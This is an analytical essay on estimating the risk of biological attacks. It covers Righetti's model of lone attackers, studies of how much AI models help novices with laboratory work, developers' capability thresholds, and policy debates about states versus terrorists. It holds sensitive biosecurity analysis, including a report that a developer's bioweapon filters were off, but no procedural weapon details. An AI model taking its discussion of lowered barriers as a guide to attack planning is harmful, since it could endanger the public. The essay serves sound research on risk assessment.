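| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| **Chance of an attack per year** | 0.60% | 0.20% | 0.07% |

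The three groups together give about a 0.87% chance of an attack per year. Righetti puts the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic at 20%, so the chance of an epidemic is about 0.17% a year.

In the original summary table, the row for operational success is labelled as the percentage who "would still be caught or stopped", but the definition elsewhere in the paper and the calculation both treat it as the percentage who succeed. Reading the label literally swaps 67% and 33%. By coincidence the total hardly changes, falling from 0.87% to 0.83%, so a reader who checked only the total would miss the mistake. But the number of capable people rises from about 152,000 to 278,000, and the biology doctorates' share of the risk falls from 70% to 36%.

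### Why the published figure is 0.15%

Righetti's own estimate for an epidemic is 0.15% a year, slightly below the 0.17% from multiplying the central values. He got it from a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each parameter from a range he considers plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The 0.15% is the median, so half of the simulated results were higher and half lower.

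Rounding could explain the whole gap. A figure of 0.3 per million might stand for anything from 0.25 to 0.35, which alone could change the largest group's contribution by up to 17% in either direction. But the median of a simulation also needn't equal the product of the central values, particularly when the ranges are lopsided. This is clearer in the number of capable people, where multiplying the central values gives 152,000 but the simulated median is 89,000. Most of that difference is probably among people without doctorates, who add little to the risk, so it has less effect on the final result.

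The gap between the median and the mean matters more. Righetti gives a 90% interval of 0.02% to 1.4% a year, or between one epidemic in 5,000 years and one in about 70. The interval stretches much further above the median than below it. If the results are roughly lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, the mean is between 0.3% and 0.4%, more than twice the median.

The same applies to deaths. Righetti reports a median of 2,000 expected deaths a year, with an interval from 146 to 35,000. On the same assumption, the mean would be about 7,000 to 9,000. A government that compares the cost of a defence with the lives it would save should use the mean because, as the National Academies committee explained, expected deaths depend on averages. Using the median would understate the benefit by a factor of about four. However, the mean is less reliable, because it depends heavily on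 how the analyst sets the upper end of each range.

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates.

| | Righetti | Reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of an epidemic per year, median | 0.15% | 0.1% |
| 90% interval | 0.02–1.4% | 0.01–1% |
| Expected deaths per year, median | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 90% interval | 146–35,000 | 100–68,000 |

The reviewers' agreement supports the arithmetic and the general plausibility of the inputs, but it only weakly confirms the result, because the reviewers could see Righetti's report. Their intervals also don't show how much they disagreed. Each end is the median of the reviewers' own limits, so the interval may not reflect a reviewer whose estimate was far lower or higher. Righetti's result isn't independent of the 2025 forecasting study either, because his inputs draw partly on it.

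### Which guess matters most?

Righetti rates the public evidence as good for the number of people and for the number of deaths in an epidemic, moderate for operational success, and poor for the other three parameters.

The laboratory success rate for people with biology doctorates is one of the poorly estimated inputs. An earlier panel of 12 experts had put it at 55–75% for highly skilled individuals. The forecasting study implied about 11%, and a rough comparison with error rates in other technical work gave 13%. Righetti chose 20%. Using 65% instead would raise the estimated annual chance of an epidemic from 0.17% to about 0.45%, and using 11% would lower it to 0.12%.

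The share of capable people who would try is even harder to pin down. The published intervals give a rough idea of how uncertain it must be. If W is the top of a 90% interval divided by the bottom, and the factors are independent and roughly lognormal, then

(ln W_total)² = (ln W₁)² + (ln W₂)² + …

The top of the interval for the whole estimate is 70 times the bottom, a W of 70. The number of capable people runs from 23,000 to 405,000, a W of about 18, and the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic runs from 10% to 40%, a W of 4. To produce the overall W of 70, the share of capable people who would try must have a W of about 17. Uncertainty about that share accounts for roughly 44% of the total variation. The number of capable people accounts for about 46%, but it combines three parameters. Even if researchers knew everything except the share who would try, the top of the interval would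 still be about 17 times the bottom.

The historical record suggests a similar spread. If people who would fail are as willing to try as people who would succeed, Righetti's figures imply about 0.65 attempts a year by people with biology doctorates or science bachelor's degrees, or 19 in 30 years. But Hadshar found only about two plotters with science degrees in 30 years who might have chosen an epidemic agent. Scaling the model down to match would cut the chance of an epidemic about tenfold, to 0.02% a year, which is the bottom of Righetti's interval.

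That isn't necessarily a better estimate, because there were fewer science graduates in the past and the public record misses some plotters. If the record misses nine in ten, Righetti's figure would be about right.

The estimate also depends on how willingness to attack differs between the groups. Righetti assumes that someone with a biology doctorate is ten times as likely to attempt an attack as someone with a science bachelor's degree. This makes some sense, since people usually choose weapons they know how to use. But if people with doctorates were no more willing than those with bachelor's degrees, the chance of an epidemic would be about 0.06% a year, so the assumption accounts for well over half of the baseline risk. Righetti suggests that national security agencies may have private data on intent. If they do, those data would probably improve the estimate more than another survey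 of biologists.

### When one success makes the next more likely

Multiplying average success rates is correct only if success at one step is independent of success at the next. People who try to build weapons differ too much for this to hold. Someone clever and patient enough to get through a hard step has a better than average chance at the next one.

If 100 of 1,000 would-be attackers are able and determined, with a 50% chance of success at every step, and the other 900 have a 1% chance, the average success rate at each step is 5.9%.

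| Number of steps | Successes to expect | Successes if the analyst multiplies the averages | Understated by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 59 | 59 | 1 |
| 2 | 25 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 0.2 | 61 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 0.01 | 516 |

The error grows with every step, so a more detailed model can be worse. An analyst who divides an attack into 17 stages and gives each a modest average chance of success will get a tiny probability whether or not the attack is that difficult. The 2006 event tree let some probabilities depend on earlier branches, which helps only if the experts can judge how strong that dependence is. Sandberg and Nelson deal with the problem more simply by tying success at every step to the same measure of power.

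Several reviewers raised this issue with an earlier draft of Righetti's model. The quantity it needs isn't how often people in general succeed operationally, but how often those who have already succeeded in the laboratory do:

P(both) = P(laboratory) × P(operational, given laboratory)

One of Righetti's methods treats the practical obstacles as four independent steps, each with a 30% failure rate, which gives about a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of completing all four. His final figures are higher, at 67% for people with biology doctorates and 33% for everyone else. Using 24% for all three groups would halve the estimated chance of an epidemic, to about 0.08% a year. Righetti made the adjustment by judgement rather than by formally modelling a correlation between the steps. That keeps the model easy to follow but makes the size of the adjustment hard to check.

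Persistence also links the steps. Righetti assumes that of the people who put in at least one month of effort, 32% continue for three months, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. In the forecasting study, the median estimate of the chance that someone with a bachelor's degree in science would succeed at the laboratory work was 0.8% after three months and 7% after a year. Combining survey answers like these, Righetti finds that 63% of this group's expected successes come from the few who continue for at least a year. The average member of the group is therefore a poor guide to those most likely to succeed. Persistence can also work against an attacker, because each extra month is another chance to get caught. In that case, multiplying the averages would overstate the danger.

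The errors in the estimates may also be linked, because an analyst who is too pessimistic about one barrier may well be too pessimistic about the others. The calculation of W above assumed independent errors, which partly cancel out. If all the errors ran in the same direction, the widths would multiply, and the 90% interval would cover a range of about 1,200 to one instead of 70 to one. That is an extreme case, but it suggests that Righetti's interval is too narrow.

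Alternative routes are another way for a simple product to go wrong. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common way to set danger thresholds for AI companies, using a six-stage model of a biological attack. They point out that at two of the stages an attacker could succeed by any of several routes. If the routes are independent and route r works with probability p_r, the chance that at least one works is

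1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If an attacker can complete a stage by any of three independent routes, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 49%. An analyst who considered only one route would put the stage at 20% and understate the risk. Treating the routes as independent can also overstate it, because an attacker who lacks the skill for one route may lack it for all three, and may not have time to try them all. Anterola and colleagues say that experts still disagree about whether these stages offer substitutable routes.

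### Why cyber models have firmer ground

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to computer crime and to biological attacks:

risk = N × P × H

Here N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm from a success. In computer crime, observed events provide some evidence about all three, so new data can correct a wrong estimate. Victims report losses, companies publish accounts of break-ins, and researchers can build a practice network and count how often an attacker gets through it.

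Anterola and colleagues argue that none of the three quantities can be observed for sophisticated biological attacks. The number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has seen an attacker complete the whole chain, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can give careful estimates with ranges, but no record exists to check them against. Anterola and colleagues therefore calculate expected harm for computer crime but decline to give a figure for biology.

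They are right about the difference, although their cyber figures show that having data does not guarantee precision. They start from an estimate that computer crime does about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central estimate, partly because many victims never report a crime. The split of the $500 billion between types of attack is their own assumption. Still, a researcher who doubts these numbers can survey more victims, but has no equivalent check for engineered epidemics.

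The contrast is weaker for small biological attacks, because records such as Binder's give a usable estimate of N and some evidence about H. Parts of a model for larger attacks can also be tested. For example, trials of novices' laboratory skills provide evidence about the laboratory success rate. But no trial can measure how many capable people would try to start an epidemic. The best evidence on that is the number of people caught attempting it, and most of what the authorities know about such cases is secret.

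## Does AI make the historical record a poor guide?

The lists of biological attacks all end in June 2024 or earlier. AI models have become much better at biology since then, so the attackers in the record had little or no help from them. Anyone who uses the record to predict the next decade assumes that such help won't matter much. Whether that is reasonable depends on which number they take from the record, because AI could change four things.

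| What AI could change | Which past rate would become misleading | Evidence about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many people are capable of an attack | Successful attacks per year | Knowledge tests, laboratory trials |
| The chance that an attempt succeeds | Share of plots that cause harm | Planning studies, laboratory trials |
| How many people want to try | Attempts per year, including failures | Arrests, misuse that AI companies observe |
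| The worst harm an attack could do | Deaths per attack | Expert judgement of whether models help to design new weapons |

AI could increase both the number of attempts and the share that succeed. Some plotters give up because the work looks too hard, so a tool that makes it easier may also persuade more people to try. If AI doubled both, there would be four times as many successful attacks. If it only made the worst attacks deadlier, counts like Binder's would look normal until the first such attack.

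### Knowledge tests and planning studies

Most of the evidence concerns uplift, which is how much a tool such as an AI model increases a person's ability to cause harm. The easiest way to look for uplift is to give a model a knowledge test. The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. It excludes explicitly hazardous material, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats it as a measure of practical knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

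Models now do far better than people on this test. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored 58%, compared with an average of 22% for the experts. Differences of a few points between models mean little, because two of Anthropic's other models rank in opposite orders on its old and new versions of the test.

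A high score shows that a model can give good advice to someone who knows what to ask, but not whether a novice would ask the right question, notice a wrong answer or have the manual skill to follow a correct one.

Planning studies involve human participants but still no laboratory work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The institute found no such trial at the six other AI companies it looked at.

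In a later exercise for Anthropic, teams that each paired a biologist with an expert in using AI planned how to defend a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, which suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise. But the graders judged only written plans, which the teams didn't have to carry out.

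Many participants in these exercises say they couldn't have managed without the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), quotes passages from Anthropic's system card reporting that 27 of 32 participants said this about Claude Mythos 5.2. Yet no report from the exercise has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The main laboratory trial also suggests that people may be poor judges of how much AI helps them.

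### What happened in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work with AI models and the internet (77 people) or with the internet alone (76). For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the laboratory work of making a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The models had no safety filters, so refusals can't explain the results.

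| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | P value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Kept cells growing | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Kept cells growing, counting only people with good attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of seeing at least this large an advantage for the AI group if AI made no difference. The researchers had chosen completion of the core tasks as their main outcome in advance, and the groups did not differ significantly on it by the usual standard of 0.05. The only significant result in the table leaves out people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and it is one of several comparisons, so it is fairly weak evidence.

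The trial found no significant difference, but with only nine successes in total, it could have missed a large effect. The 95% interval for the main ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting this.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had succeeded. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35) and the chance of completing a typical single task by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and successfully grew cells about six days sooner on average. Together, these results suggest that AI helped a little, mostly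 with getting started.

Participants in both groups said that YouTube helped them more than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped, while those with AI became less convinced that it did. This is why the opinions of people in planning exercises are weak evidence of uplift.

The trial included o3, which had outscored nearly all the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test a few months earlier. Novices with access to it and several similar models still rarely finished the work. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Anthropic's testers similarly noticed that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its mistakes more often.

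The trial was easier than a real attempt in several ways. The researchers supplied the materials and a fully equipped laboratory, and participants didn't have to keep the work secret or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks, less time than a real attacker might take. In Righetti's model of lone actors, most of the expected successes by people with a bachelor's degree in science come from the few who keep going for at least a year, and the trial doesn't show how AI would affect their chances.

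Developers have also released much stronger models since the 2025 trial, including Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. That isn't laboratory work, but it makes the trial's upper limit unreliable for 2026.

### From uplift to a base rate

Suppose AI multiplies a group's success rate by R. The overall risk rises by less than that if the group accounts for only part of the risk, or if only some of its members get useful help. If g is the group's share of the original risk and u is the share of its would-be attackers who get that help, then

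new risk / old risk = 1 + g × u × (R − 1)

In Righetti's model, people without a biology doctorate account for about 30% of the risk from lone actors. If all of them had the help that the trial measured (R = 1.32), the overall risk would rise by about 10%, taking the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.17% to 0.19%. With R at the low and high ends of the trial's interval, the yearly chance would be 0.16% and 0.24%.

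Forecasters expected a much larger change. The median expert in the 2025 forecasting study thought the risk would rise fivefold once a model matched top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. AI would have to multiply novices' success rate by about 14 to cause a fivefold rise through novices alone. The forecasters may have been thinking of other effects, such as help for trained biologists or a rise in the number of people who try.

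Help for trained biologists could matter more, because they account for the other 70% of the risk in this model. Doubling their success rate would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic to 0.29%. The trial provides no evidence about them. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices, and gave the example of a disgruntled virologist.

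In the longer run, novices have much more room to improve than people with biology doctorates. Righetti assumes that 20% of people with biology doctorates could already do the laboratory work, so AI can multiply that share by five at most. For people without a science degree, the assumed share is 0.1%, which could in principle rise a thousandfold. If AI made the laboratory work possible for everyone in the model and nothing else changed, the expected number of epidemics would rise about 100-fold, to 0.18 a year.

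So the same model gives a 10% increase from the uplift measured in 2025 and a 100-fold increase if AI removes the laboratory barrier. Nobody has shown that AI is close to doing this, but an analyst who treats the trial's result as a permanent correction to the base rate is assuming that AI will never do it.

### What a developer's threshold means

AI companies set capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger protections. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type.

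In September 2026, Anthropic said in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 that it was treating the model as having reached the first threshold but not the second. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the second either. Mowshowitz agrees with that decision, but asks what score would have changed it and doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

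The thresholds describe what a model could do for someone who wanted to attack. They don't include an estimate of how many such people there are, so a model reaching a threshold doesn't mean that an attack is now likely. "Significantly help" also can't go into the formula as R, because it isn't a number. A model that doubled a novice's chances and one that multiplied them by 50 might both meet the threshold.

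Anthropic also errs on the side of caution. It says it is hard to be fully confident that a model has passed the first threshold, and "treats" models as having passed it so that they get the protections. It also described its first such protections, for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, as precautionary. This caution is sensible when a product could be dangerous, but it makes an announcement that a model has passed a threshold weaker evidence of uplift than it sounds.

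A model below a threshold can still be dangerous. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the second threshold, but that a version without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* proposes warning levels between the two thresholds, based on which obstacles a model has removed. These levels would be more useful to threat analysts than a yes or no, because analysts build risk models from obstacles.

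The judgements rest heavily on small panels, as *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also points out. Two of the chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it zero out of four. The biologists' median score was two, which means that the model saves an expert meaningful time.

The probability of an attack also depends on whether the protections work, the u in the formula. Anthropic calls the remaining risk of a catastrophe with a known type of weapon "low, but still not negligible", without giving a figure. Such judgements can change when a company finds a gap in its protections. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic revised its February verdict in August 2026, after discovering that its biological weapons filters had been off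 for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

### Five suspicious cases

An AI company's own records show what people ask its model to do, which tests of the model's abilities don't measure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic knew of no other company that had published evidence of this kind.

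Three of the cases involved research on viruses, and two involved venoms or toxins. All five had possible peaceful uses. One virus project, for example, looked for a gene whose removal would weaken the virus, and one toxin project aimed to develop painkillers and antidepressants. Some details are still worrying. One project would have taken place at a military institute, and one researcher asked Claude to describe a toxin and viral proteins vaguely in progress reports.

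Anthropic banned the accounts but did not claim that the scientists intended harm, and said that the cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats. But Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the report before its release, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The published facts don't establish his claim. Civilian virologists in the same countries would also want the best AI models, so we would expect some cases like these even if none of those countries had a weapons programme.

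The five cases in Anthropic's report are research projects, most of them with links to a state, whereas Binder counts people who tried to hurt someone. Counting the five cases as attempted attacks would give a rate of 7.5 a year, since the report covers about eight months. That is nine times the rate of biological attacks and attempts in Binder's data, but the difference in what is counted makes the comparison misleading. If any of the five does turn out to be weapons work, it will belong in a count of state programmes.

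Most people on even a complete list of suspicious users would be innocent, for the same reason that intelligence agencies suspect many innocent countries. Suppose a million people a year ask an AI model about sensitive biology, and ten of them are planning an attack. A filter that flags 90% of the planners and 1% of everyone else will flag nine planners and about 10,000 other people. Fewer than one in 1,000 of those flagged would be planning an attack. Anthropic found a similar pattern when it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states. Most of the roughly 35 research efforts it identified were ordinary civilian science.

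The total also depends on whether Anthropic counts messages, accounts or people. In the five cases, one researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, while another account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. A stricter filter would flag more requests as suspicious even if nobody's behaviour changed. The count can also be too low, because Anthropic can't see what people ask other companies' models or models they run on their own computers.

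These records are probably most useful for spotting changes. If a company kept its filters and definitions the same for several years, a sharp rise in requests showing clear intent to harm would be evidence about willingness, where public data are weakest.

### Scarce attackers and fast models

Sceptics think AI changes little because it doesn't address the main obstacles. David Manheim, who founded a research organisation on long-term risks, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and those who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological weapon. American universities produce nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science a year, but biological attacks are still extremely rare. The trial and the older argument about tacit knowledge both support the sceptics on hands-on skill.

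The scarcity of attackers is a good reason to think the risk is low, but not to think that AI leaves it unchanged. If AI multiplied the number of people capable of an attack by ten, and the newly capable were as willing to attack as those who are capable now, the risk would be ten times as high, however rare willingness is. The sceptics' argument therefore also requires the newly capable to be less willing. Righetti assumes this, treating people without a science degree as one-thirtieth as willing as people with biology doctorates.

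Transformer quotes a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". If years of scientific training tend to weed out people who want to kill at random, untrained people could be more willing to do so than trained ones, and AI would most help the more willing group. Nobody has good data on this. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers lower barriers the most immediate risk of misuse.

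The other reply to the sceptics is that models improve within months, while attacks are so rare that a change in their rate would take years to detect. The table gives the time needed for an 80% chance of detecting a rise at the usual 5% significance level. The times were calculated as if the old rate were known exactly and every attack became public at once, so the real delays would be longer.

| Change in the rate | Biological attacks and attempts (0.81 a year) | Fatal bioterrorist incidents (one in 43 years) |
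| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles | 11 years | 390 years |
| Rises tenfold | 4 months | 13 years |

The lack of a visible increase in fatal attacks since 2024 gives sceptics little support, because even a tenfold rise in the rate would probably not be visible yet. For the same reason, people who believe the rate has risen can't point to attack data and have to rely on tests, trials and judgement. A tenfold rise in all attacks and attempts would show up quickly, which is more reassuring, as long as attackers fail often enough to give some warning. AI could also weaken that warning if it helped people succeed on their first attempt.

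## Should policy focus on small attacks, state programmes or rare catastrophes?

People who argue about biosecurity priorities often disagree about both which attackers matter most (lone actors, groups or states) and how much harm to plan for. These are separate questions, since a state may want to kill one dissident and a lone actor may want to kill millions.

| | Attacks that kill few people | Attacks that kill thousands or more |
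| --- | --- | --- |
| Lone actors and groups | Poisonings, ricin letters | An epidemic that a terrorist or insider starts |
| States | Assassination, sabotage | Biological warfare, or a leak from a weapons programme |

Someone who wants policy to focus on states could mean either cell in the bottom row, and the two need different defences. Toxicologists and bodyguards help against assassins, while treaties and vaccine factories matter more for biological warfare.

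### The case for starting with small attacks

Small attacks keep happening, so governments can see how well their defences work. Every ricin letter or hoax, even when nobody gets hurt, shows whether mailrooms, laboratories and police can identify a toxin and find the sender. Governments can't practise on a real engineered pandemic, and they might wait centuries to find out whether a policy had made one less likely.

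Most terrorists also prefer simple weapons. In CTC Sentinel (2026), the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen notes that a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016. The anthrax letters killed about a tenth as many, although the FBI's suspect was a leading biological weapons researcher. Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, but produced only crude chemical weapons.

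An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. It describes terrorists who already use chatbots to plan attacks and build bombs, and argues for dealing with likely attacks first. Applied consistently, this reasoning would also prioritise preventing conventional terrorism over preventing small biological attacks, because only about two in every 10,000 terrorist attacks are biological.

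A better reason to care about small biological attacks is that their death tolls understate the harm, since a government's reaction can do far more damage than the attack itself. The anthrax letters killed five people, but Bergen writes that they greatly influenced how President Bush and his war cabinet saw the threat from terrorists with unconventional weapons. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons Iraq didn't have, and some 200,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war. To take an invented figure, if the letters raised the probability of the invasion by just one percentage point, they would have added 2,000 expected deaths.

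Bergen thinks AI and synthetic biology could now give terrorists the mass-casualty weapons they have lacked. He takes the danger more seriously because the warnings come from leaders of the AI industry rather than from politicians. This is a weak reason because, although these industry leaders know what their models can do, they have no special knowledge of terrorists and may benefit when people think their products are powerful.

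### The case for states

In 2017 Bill Gates warned that terrorists could kill 30 million people by turning a disease into a weapon. Lentzos (2017), in *Ignore Bill Gates*, replied that terrorists might at a stretch produce a viable pathogen, but this is not the same as a sophisticated weapon. She thinks only national militaries and groups backed by a state's money and scientists might be able to develop such a weapon.

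She thinks the norm against biological weapons and doubts about their military value have held states back, but that both could weaken. New techniques might make the weapons more precise and harder to trace, and treaties may lose force as American dominance fades. She expects some states to want biological weapons for small covert operations, and others to want them for a war serious enough that they would accept the political damage. These two uses correspond to the two cells in the bottom row of the table.

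The historical death toll supports her. One Japanese attack in China during the Second World War caused an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. That averages 240 deaths a year over the 125 years from 1900 to 2025, compared with 0.2 a year from terrorist attacks with biological agents since 1970. But the 240 comes from one country in one war, so it is a poor estimate for a year of peace.

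State programmes are also large enough that spies can look for them. Montague (2023) argues that the best defence against a catastrophic weapon is to gather intelligence on the big research programme needed to create it. But the record is discouraging, since Western agencies misjudged even the huge Soviet programme.

### Counting expected deaths

Millett and Snyder-Beattie put catastrophes first. They argue that if deaths follow a power law with a heavy tail, a typical person is far more likely to die in a rare catastrophe than in one of the common small attacks. Their power law fits the data badly, but the argument can do without it. It needs only an estimate of how likely a large epidemic is, which we can multiply by the number of deaths:

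0.3% a year × 100,000 deaths = 300 expected deaths a year

| Threat | Source of the number | Deaths per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terrorist attacks with biological agents | Nine recorded deaths, 1970–2019 | 0.2 |
| Biological warfare | One outbreak with 30,000 deaths, averaged over 1900–2025 | 240 |
| Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | Experts' median forecast of 0.3% a year | At least 300 |

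On these figures, the epidemic matters about 1,700 times as much as the terrorist attacks. That ranking depends on the 0.3% figure, which is a judgement rather than a count like the nine deaths.

The judgement doesn't have to be very good, though. Small attacks and the epidemic would cause equal expected deaths only if the epidemic's yearly chance were about 1 in 550,000. In the later survey of forecasters, a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less, but even 0.005% implies five expected deaths a year, 28 times the recorded figure. Anyone who puts small attacks first on the basis of expected deaths must be extremely confident that a large epidemic won't happen. Fifty years without one can't justify that much confidence, especially when a state has already caused an outbreak almost a third as deadly.

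The comparison is much less informative about who the attacker would be. The figures for warfare and for the epidemic are close, and the uncertainty in each is far larger than the gap between them. The 0.3% also covers accidents and every kind of attacker, so it can't show whether to worry more about terrorists or governments.

A spending decision also depends on how much a measure would reduce the risk. Halving the number of terrorist attacks with biological agents would save about 0.1 lives a year. A programme that cut the risk of the epidemic by one part in 3,000 would save as many lives, but nobody could tell whether it had worked.

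### Who would cause a catastrophe?

Some people who work on catastrophic risk reverse Lentzos's ranking of attackers. One rough estimate is that non-state attackers account for 65–95% of the risk of disasters that kill a substantial fraction of humanity, state weapons programmes for 5–25%, and accidents by well-meaning scientists for 1–10%.

The reasoning is that states have mostly wanted weapons that don't spread, and would be about as reluctant to use a catastrophic pathogen as to use nuclear weapons. More than 80% of the states' share therefore comes from accidental or unauthorised releases. On this view, many people outside governments would be willing to cause a catastrophe, and only technical difficulty has stopped them.

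The claim about willing people is the weakest part of the argument, since specialists' opinions and the record of past plots both suggest there are very few. The percentages are guesses. They are also only shares of a risk, so if that risk is tiny, even eighty per cent of it could matter less than the chance of ordinary biological warfare.

Much of the disagreement with Lentzos is about timing. She expects the technical barriers to last in the near and medium term, while people who fear non-state attackers are thinking of a future in which AI has removed many of those barriers. Sandberg and Nelson's model of weak and strong actors is consistent with both views, because weak actors dominate the risk only when an attack takes few steps.

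### The lone virus terrorist

Work on AI and biosecurity has concentrated on one cell of the table, catastrophes caused by individuals. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, complain that the field is "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model". Hersman once directed the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Nelson co-wrote the model of weak and strong actors.

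They object to the choice of attacker because it leaves states and terrorist groups under-examined. They also object to the choice of weapon. Making a chemical weapon, an explosive or an agent that doesn't spread involves different work from making a virus. A test of whether an AI model could help cause a pandemic is therefore a poor guide to whether it could help with those other weapons. Some companies publish test results for pandemics but not for chemical or explosive attacks.

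They are largely right about which attackers get studied, since the main laboratory trial and Righetti's risk model both deal with individuals or small groups. But states and well-resourced teams have received some attention. Anthropic's higher threshold concerns such teams, and most of the five suspicious projects it described in September 2026 had links to a state.

Hersman and Nelson also warn that someone who explores a chemical attack with AI today may be rehearsing for a biological one. The known cases give this little support, and Aum Shinrikyo tried biological weapons before it turned to chemical ones. Companies should still look for chemical plots, but mainly because chemical attacks kill people.

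Their remedy is a partnership in which people with security clearances combine governments' secret intelligence on attackers with AI companies' data on suspicious users. This would help because intent is one of the least certain parts of any risk model, and governments and companies each hold evidence about it that the other can't see.

In reply, the defence analyst Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, doubts that such partnerships will ever exist. He also thinks the threat is remote for every type of attacker. He asks why an angry loner would attempt a biological weapon instead of buying a rifle, and challenges anyone to name an existing terrorist group with such ambitious goals. He says states could manage with the agents they already know. He would rather spend money on protecting against natural pandemics, which are much more likely, and on intelligence and laboratory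 security than on regulating AI.

A rifle would suit most would-be killers better than a biological weapon, but not the rare person who wants to kill millions. It is fair to ask which group would carry out an attack, since a threat assessment ought to identify an adversary. But in the summer of 2001 no outsider could have named the man the FBI eventually blamed for the anthrax letters, so having no name is only modestly reassuring. Mauroni's preference for spending on natural pandemics is harder to argue against, because that spending also helps against attacks.

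### The charge of exaggeration

Leitenberg accuses American officials and their advisers of exaggerating the threat and so diverting money from public health. In 2009, for example, the commission that had forecast an attack by the end of 2013 cited a projection that one small release of a pathogen could kill over 450,000 Americans, more than died in the Second World War. Leitenberg thought hundreds of deaths were more likely.

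As evidence of diversion, he reports that the Centers for Disease Control's funding for bioterrorism rose sharply between 2000 and 2008, while its funding for chronic disease stayed roughly flat. The National Institutes of Health spent only about $220 million a year on antibiotic resistance, and a good part of that went on resistance in potential bioweapons. American officials and foundations also urged African health ministries to prioritise bioterrorism, although malaria was killing at least 700,000 people a year, most of them African children.

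He argues that the spending also increased the danger. Perhaps several hundred American scientists worked with the most dangerous agents before 2001, but by August 2008 the government had authorised 14,797 to do so. The anthrax letters prompted this expansion and, if the FBI was right, came from inside the biodefence programme.

The budget trends don't prove that Congress would otherwise have spent the money on chronic disease. We can check only roughly whether the spending was excessive. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Thorstad (2023) in *Exaggerating the risks*, uses the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's value of $7.5 million for preventing one death. At that value, the $7 billion a year proposed in 2009 would have to prevent about 930 American deaths a year to break even. If the programme did this by completely preventing an epidemic with a 0.3% chance of happening each year, that epidemic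 would otherwise have to kill nearly 8 million people worldwide, assuming Americans died in proportion to their share of the world's population, about 4%.

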